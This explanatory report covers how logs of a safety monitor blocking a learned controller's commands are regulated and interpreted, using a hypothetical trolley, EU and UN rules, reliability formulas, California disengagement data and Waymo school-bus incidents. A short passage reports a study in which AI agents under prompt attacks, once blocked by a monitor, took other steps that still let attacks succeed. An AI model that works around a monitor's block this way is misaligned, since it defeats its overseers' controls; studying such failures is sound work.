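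The requirements are meant to return through the Machinery Regulation. The Commission must add rules to Annex III of that regulation that reflect the AI Act's technical requirements, including Article 12, and several of its other articles, including Article 19. The rules must apply by 2 August 2028 and will cover only AI that counts as high-risk because it is a safety component of a machine or is itself such a machine.

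The trolley's network may never qualify as a safety component. Under the European Union's amended definition, an AI system is a safety component if it is meant to prevent or reduce risks, or if its failure would endanger people or property. The owner can argue that the network only moves goods and that the monitor catches its mistakes, which is a good argument as long as the monitor works. An authority might reply that the network is dangerous in itself because it can drive the trolley off its rail, and that the monitor exists because of this danger.

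The list of articles that the new machinery rules must reflect omits Article 26, which contains the deployer's duty to keep logs. Article 19 covers only logs under the provider's control, and the trolley's log will often sit on the customer's server, where the maker might not control it. Unless the Commission goes beyond its list, the customer might have no duty to keep that log either. The Machinery Regulation's one-year rule would help, but only for systems that count as self-evolving.

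The wording of the AI Act's logging articles has not changed, and they will still apply directly to some physical systems. For example, they will apply to AI safety components in passenger lifts from 2 August 2028. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the Act's separate list of high-risk uses, which includes safety components of electricity and water supply. Systems already on the market by then generally come under the rules only if their design changes significantly. The Commission can also limit the logging duty where a product's own safety law already gives equal protection.

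### Recorders for automated driving

Cars have separate rules. UN Regulation No 157 covers automated lane-keeping systems, which steer and control speed within a motorway lane. It requires a data storage system for automated driving that records a fixed list of events, including activation and deactivation of the lane-keeping system, requests for the driver to take over, emergency manoeuvres, detected collisions and severe failures.

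Each entry records the type of event, the date and time, and, where relevant, the reason. The software version must also be identifiable. This is enough to show whether the driver or the system was in control at a given moment, but far too little to reconstruct a decision, because an entry contains neither the proposed nor the applied command.

Suppose the car's network proposes a steering command that would take the car slightly over the lane marking, and a monitor corrects it. The UN rule does not require an entry for the correction alone. If the monitor responds with an emergency manoeuvre, the recorder stores when the manoeuvre began and ended. The regulation sets no fixed period for keeping entries, and new entries replace the oldest once the memory is full. National or regional law determines who may obtain the data. The crash recorder found in many cars would not capture the lane correction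 either, because it saves data only around a crash or a similar trigger.

China's national standard GB 44497-2024, which took effect on 1 January 2026, makes a recorder compulsory. This recorder too is organised around events, such as the system switching on or off, requests to take over and collisions, so a small correction inside the software would probably leave no entry. Access to the data depends on both the standard and other Chinese laws.

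### The same blocked command under each rule

The table applies the European and UN rules to one blocked command that harmed nobody. The AI Act row assumes a high-risk lift controller, and the last row assumes a car with automated lane keeping.

| Rule | Must someone record it? | For how long? | Who is responsible? | Can an outsider obtain it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machinery Regulation, broad reading or a network that still learns | Yes | One year | The maker builds in the function, but the text names no keeper | A national authority, on a reasoned request |
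| Machinery Regulation, narrow reading and a frozen network | No | – | – | – |
| AI Act | Probably, as a sign of possible risk | At least six months | Provider and deployer, each for the logs it controls | A national authority, on a reasoned request |
| UN Regulation No 157 | Only if it leads to a listed event | Until newer entries replace it | The carmaker fits the recorder | As national or regional law allows |

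A member of the public cannot get access to the entry in any of these cases just by asking. A court can order a company to hand over its records, as in the Florida case against Tesla, but people rarely have grounds to sue over a blocked command that hurt nobody. An authority has to give reasons for its request, which is difficult if it does not know that anything happened.

The trolley's buyer, insurer or landlord can close this gap with a contract that requires copies of the log to be sent to an outside server, a longer retention period and a right to inspect the log before any accident. The parties should describe this log as separate from the compulsory record, so that nobody can cite the word "exclusively" in the Machinery Regulation as a reason to withhold it.

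## What counts of attempts over time can show

An insurer can count the attempts in a year of the trolley's log to see how often the monitor was needed to check the network. The risk of an accident also depends on how likely the monitor is to be broken when an attempt occurs.

### Attempts as demands on the monitor

Functional safety is the branch of engineering that deals with protective systems such as emergency valves and interlocks. Two of its main standards, IEC 61508 and IEC 61511 (which covers the process industry), start from the concept of a demand, an occasion on which a protective function has to act. Each attempt by the trolley's network is a demand on the monitor, although an episode of many attempts is better counted as one.

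*Whitepaper on the topic of how to manage safety instrumented functions (SIFs)* (Lundteigen, Håbrekke and Lee, 2025) describes the three modes in which a safety function can operate under IEC 61511. Demands on the function come at most once a year in low-demand mode and more often in high-demand mode. In continuous mode, the function keeps the process safe as part of normal operation. Engineers rate a low-demand function by its probability of failing on demand and a continuous one by its failures per hour. For high-demand functions, the standard allows either measure but has no guidance on which to use.

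The frequency of demands matters because a monitor can fail without anyone noticing. Lundteigen and Rausand point out in *Demand Modes and Performance Measures for Reliability* that a dangerous failure in a rarely used function may stay hidden for some time and does no harm until a demand comes. If the trolley's monitor froze in a state where it approved every command, the trolley would run normally until the network next sent a command that the monitor should block.

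Let r be the number of such hidden failures per year, T the time in years between tests of the monitor, and D the number of demands per year. If the monitor fails at time s after a test, it stays broken for T − s years unless an accident reveals the fault first. The probability of at least one demand in that time is 1 − e^(−D(T − s)). Averaging this probability over all values of s from 0 to T and multiplying by r gives

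accident rate ≈ r[1 − (1 − e^(−DT))/(DT)].

The table uses r = 0.02, or one hidden failure in 50 years, and a test once a year.

| Demands per year | Accidents per year | Shortcut, D × rT/2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.0043 | 0.005 |
| 1 | 0.0074 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.0114 | 0.02 |
| 6 | 0.0167 | 0.06 |
| 20 | 0.0190 | 0.2 |

When demands increase twelvefold, from 0.5 to 6 a year, the accident rate increases only about fourfold, from about 0.004 to 0.017. The rate cannot exceed 0.02, because an accident can happen only after a hidden failure.

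The shortcut in the last column multiplies the demand rate by the average probability that the monitor is broken, rT/2. *Partial Proof Testing Example*, from Britain's workplace safety regulator, HSE, restricts rT/2 to functions with at most one demand a year and at most two per test. With six demands a year, the shortcut gives three times as many accidents as there are hidden failures, because it counts every demand made while the monitor is broken as an accident, as if nobody repaired the monitor after the first one.

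Other formulas cover demand rates between low and high. Analog Devices' *Hazardous event rate* quotes one from an IEC technical report, r(1 − e^(−DT/2)), which in effect places every failure halfway between two tests. It gives 0.0044 for half a demand a year and 0.019 for six. Hokstad (2014) calls the standard's division into low and high demand somewhat arbitrary, and *An Exact Formula for the Hazardous Event Frequency* replaces it with a single formula for all demand rates.

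Because the curve flattens, halving the number of attempts reduces accidents less when attempts are frequent. If retraining reduces the network's attempts from 0.5 to 0.25 a year, the accident rate falls by 46%. If it reduces them from six to three a year, the rate falls by only 18%. A network that makes attempts every day is already close to the maximum accident rate, so halving its attempts would hardly make the trolley safer.

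More frequent tests can lower the accident rate more. The bracket depends only on the product DT, so with six demands a year, monthly tests bring the rate back down to 0.0043. But the required frequency can become impractical. In an example from Lundteigen and colleagues, an emergency valve in a gas flare system needs about four tests a year to meet its target when it faces two demands a year, and 36 when it faces 20. They consider very frequent testing unrealistic, partly because it wears out the equipment, and suggest giving some credit for demands that the valve handled correctly. The trolley's monitor is easier to test, since a program can send it a forbidden command before each run while the motor is off.

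A successful intervention also tests part of the monitor. If the monitor blocks a request for 3 m/s, its speed check works, but its position check may still be broken.

The formula rests on several assumptions:

- The monitor fails at a constant, low rate.
- Each test finds every fault, and repairs take no time.
- Every demand on a broken monitor causes an accident, after which somebody repairs the monitor.
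- Demands come at random, at a constant rate, and regardless of the monitor's condition.

The last assumption is doubtful for a learned controller. Shared conditions such as fog can make demands cluster when the monitor is least reliable, and accidents will then be more frequent than the formula predicts. The formula also leaves out faults present from the start, such as a limit entered incorrectly.

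Designers usually have to guess D before the machine runs. *The Unverifiable Demand Rate*, from the safety equipment certifier exida, warns that the accident rate can exceed the tolerable limit if the real demand rate is higher than assumed. A log of attempts replaces the guess with a measurement. If the trolley's designer assumed one demand every two years and the log shows six in the first year, the expected accident rate is about four times what the designer calculated.

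### When the log shows no events

If the log shows no attempts in 1,000 hours, the true rate may still be above zero. If attempts occur at a constant rate of λ per hour, the probability of seeing none in t hours is e^(−λt). This probability is 5% when λ is about 3/t, so the 95% upper bound on the rate after 1,000 hours is about 0.003 attempts an hour. At any higher rate, the chance of seeing no attempts in that time would be below 5%. A trolley that ran all year at 0.003 attempts an hour would make about 26 attempts.

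The bound holds only if conditions stayed constant and the log would have shown every attempt. If the monitor recognises only half of all attempts, the bound doubles to 0.006 an hour. If the recorder froze for 200 of the 1,000 hours, only 800 count, and the bound rises to 0.00375. If the owner loaded a new version of the network after 700 hours, only the remaining 300 count for that version, and its bound is 0.01. A thousand hours with light loads support no bound for heavy loads.

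For the same reason, a log with no events cannot establish extreme reliability. Supporting a rate of one event in a billion hours would take three billion hours without an event, or 34 years for a fleet of 10,000 trolleys running day and night.

### Comparing months and versions

Counts from different periods are comparable only after dividing by exposure, the amount of opportunity for an attempt. The choice of exposure can reverse the result:

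| | January | February |
|---|---|---|
| Episodes | 30 | 45 |
| Hours of running | 100 | 300 |
| Approaches to an end of the rail | 2,000 | 1,500 |
| Episodes per 100 hours | 30 | 15 |
| Episodes per 1,000 approaches | 15 | 30 |

The hourly rate halved while the rate per approach doubled. If nearly all the attempts happen near the ends of the rail, the rate per approach is the fairer measure, and the network did worse in February. Calculating that rate requires a record of every approach, including those with no attempt.

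Suppose the owner replaces the network. The old version had 12 episodes in 300 hours, and the new one has 8 in its first 100, so the hourly rate has doubled from 0.04 to 0.08. If the two versions were equally good, each of the 20 episodes would have had a one-in-four chance of falling in the last 100 hours. Eight or more would fall there about 10% of the time, so the evidence against the new version is weak. With twice as many hours for each version and the same two rates, the probability of a split at least this uneven against the new version drops to about 3%. Even then, a change in the trolley's work might have caused the increase instead of the new network.

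If an owner repeats this calculation every evening and reacts to the first result below 5%, the overall risk of a false alarm is well above 5%, because each evening brings another chance of one.

### A test that allows constant checking

Some statistical tests keep their error rate no matter how often someone checks the result. *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (Cao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) applies one to machines whose safety argument is itself learned in training.

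Their barrier certificate is a nonnegative function B of the machine's state. Unlike the function h used earlier for the trolley, B is low where the machine is safe and at least 1 everywhere outside the safe set. If the expected value of B never rises from one step to the next, the probability of ever leaving the safe set is at most the starting value of B. A machine that starts at B = 0.04 would then have at least a 96% chance of staying safe. But a neural network that learns B from data may get it wrong, or the machine may change after training.

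The test works like a series of bets against the certificate. Before each step, the program chooses a stake λ. After the step, it calculates the factor

E = 1 + λ(B_new − B_old).

The factor is above 1 when B rises and below 1 when it falls. The stake may not exceed 1/B_old, which keeps E from becoming negative. The program starts at 1 and multiplies by each new factor, and the running product is the evidence against the certificate.

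If the certificate is valid, these bets are at best fair. A gambler who starts with $1 and makes only such bets has at most a 5% chance of ever holding $20. In general, the probability that the product ever reaches 1/α is at most α, so the program raises an alarm when the product reaches 1/α. It can check after every step without raising the risk of a false alarm above α.

Suppose B starts at 0.04 and rises by 10% at each step, and the program always stakes the maximum. Every factor is then 1.1. With α = 0.05, the threshold is 20. The product is 19.2 after 31 steps and 21.1 after 32, so the alarm comes at step 32. B has risen to 0.84 by then, so the machine is still inside the safe set. If one step had a factor of 0.5 instead of 1.1, the alarm would come eight steps later.

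The same approach works for the trolley's counts. The test treats the old network's rate of 0.04 episodes an hour as known and checks whether the new network's rate is higher. The evidence starts at 1, doubles with each episode and is multiplied by e^(−0.04) every hour, a drop of about 4%. Eight episodes in 100 hours bring it to 4.7, which is too low for an alarm, but sixteen in 200 hours bring it to 22, which is high enough. The owner can check this number every evening.

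Cao and colleagues' program stakes more when B has recently been rising and nothing when B has been falling. They simulated 1,000 runs from each of 1,000 starting points, with α set to 5%. With a valid certificate, the alarm rate was at most 0.9% from any starting point. With an invalid certificate learned by a network, the alarm rate exceeded 5% for 79% of the starting points, compared with 24% for a program that always staked the maximum.

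The guarantee covers a single run, because the evidence resets to 1 at the start of each run. Over 100 runs with a valid certificate, there could be five false alarms on average. Keeping the risk of any false alarm in 100 runs below 5% would mean raising the threshold from 20 to 2,000, which would make the test slower to react.

### The robot trial

Cao and colleagues also tested the method on a simulated robot arm. A pretrained network called π0.5, which turns camera images and written instructions into movements, had to open a drawer, put a bowl on a plate and put a wine bottle on a rack. The safe set was a box around the workspace. The researchers introduced six faults, such as rotating the network's movement commands by 90 degrees or pushing the hand with a constant force, and ran each one 30 times. When the alarm sounded, the robot stopped and locked its joints.

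Without the automatic stop, the arm left the box in 83 of the 180 faulty runs. With it, the arm left in 19. There were no alarms in 30 runs without a fault.

These results depend on a threshold that starts low, so that the alarm can come early. Starting low weakens the guarantee against false alarms. The researchers repeated the trial with two stricter thresholds, all with α = 0.1 and runs of up to 300 steps:

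| Threshold during the run | Guaranteed limit on false alarms | Faulty runs that left the box |
|---|---|---|
| Rises from 3.7 to 10 | 27% | 19 |
| Stays at 10 | 10% | 40 |
| Falls from 546 to 10 | 10% | 65 |

The stop also ended some runs that would have succeeded. The robot completed its task in 12 of the faulty runs without the stop and in 10 with it.

The alarm means only that B has risen in a way that would be unlikely if the certificate were valid, not that the machine is about to leave the safe set. When the researchers pushed the hand with a force of 10 newtons, the arm never left the box, but the alarm sounded in 15 of the 30 runs. In another simulation, a disturbance that made the certificate invalid set off the alarm in 47% of a million runs, none of which left the safe set.

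The opposite error is more dangerous. Under some faults, the arm left the box within 35 to 39 steps, before enough evidence had accumulated. At full speed, the 32 steps in the earlier example would take the trolley 3.2 m along its rail. The test is therefore useful for checking whether the safety argument still holds, but it cannot replace a monitor that checks each command.

### California's disengagement reports

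California uses intervention counts for automated cars tested on public roads, where a person does the monitor's job. The testing companies employ safety drivers, who take over when something seems wrong. Each takeover is called a disengagement. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) has required companies to report disengagements every year since 2014, according to its *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test* (2026).

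The table's 2017 figures come from Insurance Journal. The later ones come from *New CA DMV Numbers Show Uber Robotaxi Partner Nuro Could Not Go*, a press release by the campaign group Consumer Watchdog, based on DMV data. Each reporting year ends in November.

| Company and year | Test miles | Disengagements | Miles per disengagement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo, 2017 | 352,545 | 63 | 5,596 |
| Cruise, 2017 | 127,516 | 105 | 1,214 |
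| Nuro, 2024 | 210,544 | 103 | 2,044 |
| Nuro, 2025 | 157,561 | 244 | 646 |
| Waymo, 2025 | 3,346,709 | 174 | 19,234 |
| Zoox, 2025 | 1,213,646 | 20 | 60,682 |

By this measure, Zoox did three times as well as Waymo in 2025. Chance does not explain the gap, because even with only 20 disengagements, the 95% confidence interval for Zoox is about 39,000 to 99,000 miles per disengagement, well above Waymo's figure.

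The gap may still have little to do with safety. Robohub's *What do California disengagement reports tell us?* (2019) objects that teams report different things, that some disengagements matter much more than others, and that some companies test on harder roads. Companies also train safety drivers to take over whenever they feel uncomfortable, so a cautious company gets a worse number than a careless one. Any company can improve its number by telling drivers to wait longer before taking over, but this makes testing more dangerous.

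A count can rise while a system is improving. If a company starts testing in rain, its cars will probably need more help at first. Nuro's disengagement rate more than tripled between 2024 and 2025, but the totals alone cannot show whether its software got worse, its routes got harder or its drivers became more careful.

The reports also leave out a growing part of the driving, because companies need not report disengagements for cars that operate under a deployment permit, which follows the testing stage. Test mileage fell from over 9 million miles to about 4.5 million in the year to November 2024, according to California DMV's *Over 4 Million Test Miles Logged by Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders* (2025), and was back above 9 million a year later, so raw totals from different years are not comparable. About 553,000 of the 4.5 million miles had no safety driver, and including them when calculating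 how often safety drivers took over would understate the rate.

Companies have criticised the reports for years. Urmson (2020), in *Defining Progress in 2020*, argued on behalf of the self-driving company Aurora against using miles and disengagement rates to measure progress. Waymo has said that the metric "does not provide relevant insights" into its technology (quoted in Fenwick's *Autonomous Vehicle Reporting Data Is Driving AV Innovation Right Off the Road*). The DMV says it did not design the reports for comparing companies.

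A reasonable defence of disengagement counts is that deaths are too rare to measure at this scale, while disengagements are frequent enough to count. Consumer Watchdog quotes the research organisation RAND as saying that automated cars would need hundreds of millions of miles, and sometimes billions, to demonstrate their safety. Even if nobody had died in Waymo's 3.3 million test miles, the 95% upper bound would be about 90 deaths per 100 million miles, compared with a little over one for American traffic as a whole. A jump in disengagements as large as Nuro's is a good reason to ask the company what changed. Fenwick, a law firm, attributes the problem with the counts to a lack of guidance on how companies should word their reports, which better rules could fix.

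On balance, disengagement counts are a poor way to rank companies because they depend on driver caution and road difficulty as well as software quality. They work better for tracking one company over time, provided it reports what else changed.

### The rule now in force

The California DMV has dropped the old reports. Its *Final Statement of Reasons* says they "did not provide meaningful safety insights" because they included precautionary and routine takeovers. The department adopted the new rules on 28 April 2026, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). The main reporting duties begin 120 days after the rules take effect, which would be late August 2026 if they took effect on the day of adoption.

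California DMV's *Order to Adopt* requires companies to report each month every case in which a test driver took over because a system failure kept the car from driving reliably. They must give the time, place and cause in plain language, and must report a failure even if their simulations predict that it would have done no harm. A separate monthly report gives each car's miles in automated mode, so the public could calculate reported failures per mile if the DMV publishes both reports.

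The new count excludes takeovers that drivers make just to be careful, but it relies more on the company's judgement of why the driver took over. Suppose every part is working but the network misjudges a pedestrian, as Uber's software did in Tempe, and the driver brakes in time. The rule's definition of a failure includes degraded performance, so the company should probably report this. But it might classify the takeover as a precaution and leave it out. The DMV can ask for sensor data from up to 30 seconds before a reported failure, but it may never learn of an event that the company did not report.

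Another new measure, hard braking, depends less on judgement because anyone with the car's speed record can check it. On roads with a speed limit of at least 35 mph, companies must report every time an automated test car brakes harder than 5 m/s² for at least half a second and slows by at least 3 m/s. They must also report what kind of object the system was braking for, if it recognised one, along with the distance and closing speed.

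Hard braking is still an ambiguous sign of danger. The count goes up by one when a car correctly brakes hard for a child who runs into the road, but not when a car never detects the child. If that car hit the child, the collision would appear in the separate crash reports.

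## What a log cannot show about the controller

The trolley's log can mislead readers even when every entry is correct. The log alone cannot show that a controller with no recorded attempts to exceed its limits is safe, that one with many would have caused accidents without its monitor, or what a controller was trying to do.

### No attempts in the log

Suppose the trolley runs for 1,000 hours without a logged attempt, and its owner concludes that the network is safe. The argument has four premises:

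1. The monitor was working and would have caught any attempt.
2. The limits cover every harm that matters.
3. The 1,000 hours were typical of how the trolley will run in future.
4. The network will stay the same.

A clean log can mean either that the controller was faultless or that the monitor had frozen. Sending the monitor a forbidden command before each run checks that it is working, and also tests the recorder if the log shows the block. This proves only that the monitor catches commands of the kind tested.

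It is harder to establish that the logged conditions were typical. If the trolley spent all 1,000 hours between 2 and 15 m, the network never had to stop near the end of the rail, so the clean log is no evidence that it can. The log contains every position and speed, so the owner can check for this and confine the trolley to the range it has already covered. Neither step helps with conditions the log leaves out, such as oil on the rail.

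A checksum can confirm that a network has not changed, but most owners eventually replace the network, often to fix a fault that the new version may still have. Waymo's recall of December 2025 was meant to stop its cars from passing school buses. In November 2026 NHTSA, the American road safety regulator, began examining whether the recall had worked, as Chen (2026) reports in *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*. According to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*, most of the reported incidents happened after 17 November 2025, the date by which Waymo said all its cars had the corrected software. The period after the fix is much longer than the few months of school before it, so this does not mean the new software is worse. The case is one more reason to restart the count with each version.

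### Harm inside every limit

The weakest premise is that the limits cover every harm. Suppose the trolley carries drums in a chemical plant, with one mixing tank at 6 m and another at 16 m. The order is for a drum of acid at 6 m, but the network takes it to 16 m, where a worker empties it into the wrong tank. The trolley never exceeds 2 m/s or comes near the end of the rail, so the monitor approves every command and the log shows no attempts to exceed a limit.

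The log shows that the trolley stopped at 16 m, so anyone who compares it with the list of orders will find the mistake. The owner could also turn the order into a limit, so that the monitor lets the trolley unload only where the drum's barcode matches the order. This would prevent the mistake if the barcode is right, but somebody has to think of the rule first, so a clean log covers only the harms that somebody has listed.

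A driverless car that stops in a junction breaks no speed limit, but it may block an ambulance. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* lists immobilised vehicles among the events that companies must now report.

One of the Austin school bus incidents shows how a car can do the wrong thing without measurably dangerous driving. On the morning of 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car approached a bus that was picking up children with its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. According to the NTSB's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the car was the first vehicle to stop. It then sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the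 bus without a crash while the arms were still out.

A monitor that checked only speed, lane and distance would probably have approved the whole manoeuvre. Adding a rule about school buses might not have changed the outcome. The car had already stopped and requested the right information, but it acted on a false answer, and a monitor that relied on the same answer would have let the car proceed.

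### Commands that are wrong for the moment

A command can also be right when the controller chooses it and wrong by the time it takes effect. D'Agati, Tricomi and colleagues (2026) call this the execution gap in *Execution-Time Validation of Context-Carrying Action Intents in Industrial Cyber-Physical Systems*. In their example, a planner built on a language model decides to restart a conveyor. The model takes about a second, and the command may then wait for a person to confirm it. Meanwhile, an operator pauses the line to clear a jam. The restart command is still well formed and the action is a normal one, but somebody may now have their hands in the machine.

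A last check before the restart helps only if it detects the pause. Industrial software often checks a copy of the line's state, which lags behind the original. In D'Agati and colleagues' experiments, such checks missed pauses that came anywhere from a few milliseconds to over 100 milliseconds after the planner submitted its command. Closing this gap took a check inside the controller that runs the line, at the moment it acts. They compared an ordinary interlock, which looks at the current state, with a check that the state has not changed since the decision:

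| What happens before the restart | Interlock | Check for changes |
|---|---|---|
| The operator pauses the line | Refuses | Refuses |
| The operator pauses the line and then resumes it | Accepts | Refuses |
| Another computer switches the line to a different product | May accept | May accept |

Both checks can fail in the last case because the line's controller holds only a copy of the other computer's data.

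Checking for changes can also block good commands. If a sensor reports 20 times a second and the check compares two readings taken 50 milliseconds apart, an update always falls between them. A check that counted every update in the plant would then cancel every command. D'Agati and colleagues avoided this by counting only changes that made one of the command's stated conditions true or false. However, the check cannot detect a change in an important condition if the planner left that condition out and the operator did not make it compulsory. D'Agati and colleagues therefore claim only to check that a command is valid, not that it is physically safe.

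Self-driving cars have the same problem. *Waymo issues double safety recall days after California bans robotaxis from freeways* (Sinkewicz, 2026) reports that two recalls in November 2026 concerned closed freeway lanes and places where people direct traffic by hand. Holding 60 mph in the middle of a lane is correct only if the lane is open.

### What engineers built interlocks to do

NSPE's *The Engineer's Duty in the Age of Industrial AI* (2026), an essay by the engineer Steve Yates, argues that AI systems increasingly make decisions that existing interlocks were not designed to govern. Yates accepts that interlocks are adequate when an AI system only optimises a process within the limits they enforce. He is concerned about systems that make operational decisions, such as when to resume work. The main functional safety standards, including IEC 61508 and IEC 61511, were written for deterministic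 control systems, and he notes that they do not address models whose behaviour drifts.

His main example comes from the Goonyella Riverside coal mine in Queensland in 2023. The mine's driverless trucks had lost their connection to the central system, so an excavator operator lowered his bucket to the ground and left his cab. As he was going back to it, the connection returned, and one of the trucks started moving again and reversed into the excavator. Nobody was injured.

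Ordinary hand-written software could make the same mistake, so the accident is weak evidence about learned controllers. A new interlock could also prevent a repeat by keeping each truck stopped after an outage until a person confirms that the area is clear. But the accident supports a more modest version of Yates's argument. Interlocks guard against dangers that somebody foresaw, and there are more dangers to foresee when a controller can make more kinds of decision.

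### Requirements that no monitor can check

Some requirements cannot become limits. In the formal theory given in *Runtime Verification*, a set of lecture notes from 2026, a requirement is monitorable if, whatever has happened so far, some finite continuation could settle for good whether it is met. "The trolley never leaves the rail" and "the trolley reaches the far station at least once" are both monitorable, because leaving the rail once would violate the first and arriving once would satisfy the second.

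The requirement "the trolley eventually delivers every load" is not monitorable, because no log of any length can prove or disprove it. The trolley might still deliver a load that has waited for a year, and it might never deliver the next load even if it has delivered every one so far. Engineers can usually solve this by adding a deadline, because they can use a clock to check whether the trolley delivered each load within, say, ten minutes.

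A requirement may pass this test and still be impossible to check on a real machine. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* lists several obstacles that also apply to the trolley. The monitor may lack a sensor for the relevant physical state, such as a crack in a wheel. The answer may depend on the future, such as whether a worker is about to step onto the rail. The calculation may also take too long, since predicting whether liquid will slosh out of an open tank could easily take more than the 50 milliseconds in one cycle. If the monitor does not check a requirement, the log will contain no attempts to break it, however badly the network behaves.

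### Many attempts in the log

Now suppose the log shows 40 attempts in a year, and an insurer concludes that the monitor prevented 40 accidents. That needs three premises:

1. All 40 commands really were attempts.
2. Each would have led to an accident if it had reached the motor.
3. The same 40 situations would have arisen without the monitor.

Some of the 40 may be false interventions, but an investigator can weed these out by recalculating each verdict.

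An accident would not necessarily have followed if the command to hold 2 m/s at 18.75 m had gone through. An attempt to pass the position limit takes the trolley out of its recoverable set, but the monitor calculates that set with a cautious figure for the brake, and the outcome would also have depended on what the network did next. The table shows three ways the run could have continued.

| The network's next command | Actual braking | Result |
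|---|---|---|
| Full braking, one cycle later | 2.2 m/s² | The trolley stops at 19.96 m |
| Full braking, one cycle later | 2 m/s² | It reaches the end of the rail at 0.45 m/s |
| Hold 2 m/s | Not used | It reaches the end at 2 m/s |

At 0.45 m/s, a rubber buffer might absorb the impact without damage. A stronger brake or a late correction might also prevent an accident, and the log entry for the blocked command would be the same in all three cases. The insurer can reply that nobody should rely on a stronger brake or a late correction. This is a good reason to keep the monitor, but it doesn't show that all 40 attempts would have caused accidents.

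The last premise fails because an intervention changes what happens afterward. If the trolley had crashed in March, it might have spent April in a workshop, or the owner might have replaced the network. Some of the later attempts would never have happened and others might have replaced them, but nobody can observe how that year would have gone.

*What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) proves a related result for software agents that send emails and make payments. The paper constructs two systems that behave identically when nothing blocks them, with monitors that have the same error rates. If the first step is blocked, one system ends safely while the other proposes a new violation. Therefore, no number of records of unblocked runs can show what blocking would achieve. The same reasoning applies to the trolley's log, although it lacks the unblocked runs instead.

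Ray also reran 389 tasks with and without a monitor while attackers tried to mislead the agent. With a strict monitor, 34 attacks succeeded only in the unmonitored run and 5 only in the monitored one. With a more lenient monitor, the figures were 29 and 22. Blocking a command evidently led the agent in some runs to take other steps that still let the attack succeed, although part of the difference could be chance if the agent's answers vary from run to run.

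### What a simulation can recover

An investigator can use replay to confirm that the network would propose the same command again. To find out what would have happened next, the investigator has to let the network drive a simulated trolley from the recorded state. This is fairly reliable for a machine with two state variables and nobody nearby. The investigator starts the simulation at 18.75 m and 2 m/s, tries several values for the brake, and notes which row of the table each one produces. The simulation relies on a complete record of the state, including any memory in the network, and an accurate model of the trolley.

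A simulation of a machine operating among people also needs assumptions about how those people would behave. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall, Daniel and colleagues, 2020) describes an early large-scale attempt at such simulation. In 2019 Waymo's cars drove 6.1 million miles around Phoenix with trained drivers, who sometimes took over. For each takeover, Waymo ran the same software version on the recorded sensor data, starting from the car's position and speed just before the driver took over. It then compared the car's simulated path with the recorded paths of other road users.

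An overlap between two paths in simulation did not prove that the cars would have collided. Suppose the software would have slowed for a pedestrian, but the driver took over and kept going. The car behind had no reason to brake, so a simulation that simply replays its recorded path would run it into the slower, simulated Waymo car. Waymo therefore replaced the other driver's recorded movement with a model of how a person would have reacted.

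The simulations found 29 contacts, in addition to 18 that really happened. More than 99.9% of the takeovers led to no simulated contact, so there must have been more than 29,000 takeovers. Counting each one as a prevented collision would have overstated the number prevented at least a thousandfold. This comparison exaggerates the problem with a log of attempts, though, because Waymo's total included routine takeovers that had nothing to do with safety. The simulated count is also uncertain because the model gave each person a single fixed reaction, while real people vary. Schwall and colleagues call such simulations informative but not definitive.

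Newer methods use a model to generate video of what a car's camera would have recorded if the car had acted differently. Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?*, found a basic fault in how people use these models. The model usually receives the recording only up to the changed action, so it can produce a realistic future that omits something that actually happened, such as a car coming out of a side street.

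To predict what would have happened if the controller had acted differently, causal theory prescribes three steps: use the whole recording to infer what the surroundings were like, change the action, and predict the result in those surroundings. Zhang, Cui and colleagues tested this on 186 cases in a simulator that can run the same scene twice. They used a scale where 0 means that the model's video left out the event and 1 means that it reproduced it. Two models scored 0.38 and 0.31 with the usual method, which leaves out the later part of the recording, and 0.70 and 0.67 when that part was included.

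Suppose a worker steps onto the trolley's rail at 19.5 m, half a second after the monitor brakes. A simulation of the run without the braking, based only on the earlier log entries, contains no worker and ends with the trolley at the buffer. If the simulation also uses later camera footage, it ends with an injury, but it then assumes that the worker would have stepped out in front of a trolley that was not slowing down, which is doubtful.

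That assumption becomes less reliable the further ahead one predicts. Zhang, Cui and colleagues predict only one second ahead, because people need about that long to react. *Discovering Avoidable Planner Failures of Autonomous Vehicles using Counterfactual Analysis* (2020) likewise restarts its simulations only shortly before a failure, since an earlier restart could change the whole course of events. The insurer can therefore reasonably estimate what each attempt would have led to in the next second or two. To estimate what would have happened in a year without the monitor, the insurer would have to simulate the whole year, inventing the loads, workers and repairs.

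### What the controller was trying to do

A reader who sees repeated late braking in a log might infer that the network was trying to save time. This inference assumes that the log contains everything the network received and proposed, that two networks with the same log work in the same way, and that the process inside the network amounts to having an aim.

Better recording can largely satisfy the first assumption. The second is false, as two trolley networks with memory show. In every logged run, the trolley starts from rest at 2 m, accelerates to 2 m/s and begins to brake at 17 m, which it reaches after 8.1 seconds, or 162 cycles. One network brakes when the position reads 17 m, while the other ignores the position and brakes after 162 cycles. Their logs are identical and show no attempts.

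Further tests can separate them:

| Test | Position network | Timer network |
|---|---|---|
| Altered input: replay a run with 1 m added to every position | Proposes braking 10 cycles earlier | Proposes braking at the same cycle |
| New condition: start at 5 m | Brakes at 17 m | Keeps full speed until the monitor intervenes |
| Inspection: look for an internal value that counts cycles | Finds no counter that affects braking | Finds one that triggers braking |

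Without a monitor, the timer network would reach the end of the rail at full speed in the run from 5 m, just as its 162 cycles ended.

*'Put the Car on the Stand'* (2023) uses altered inputs to investigate a simulated crash. A turning truck hides a pedestrian from a self-driving car. The investigator asks whether the car would have braked harder if it had been warned about the pedestrian, and less if its sensors had mistaken the pedestrian for a cyclist. The answers show which information the decision depended on. In the Austin case, an investigator could rerun the software with the assistant's answer changed from "No" to "Yes". If the car still drove past the bus, the assistant's mistake did not cause it to do so.

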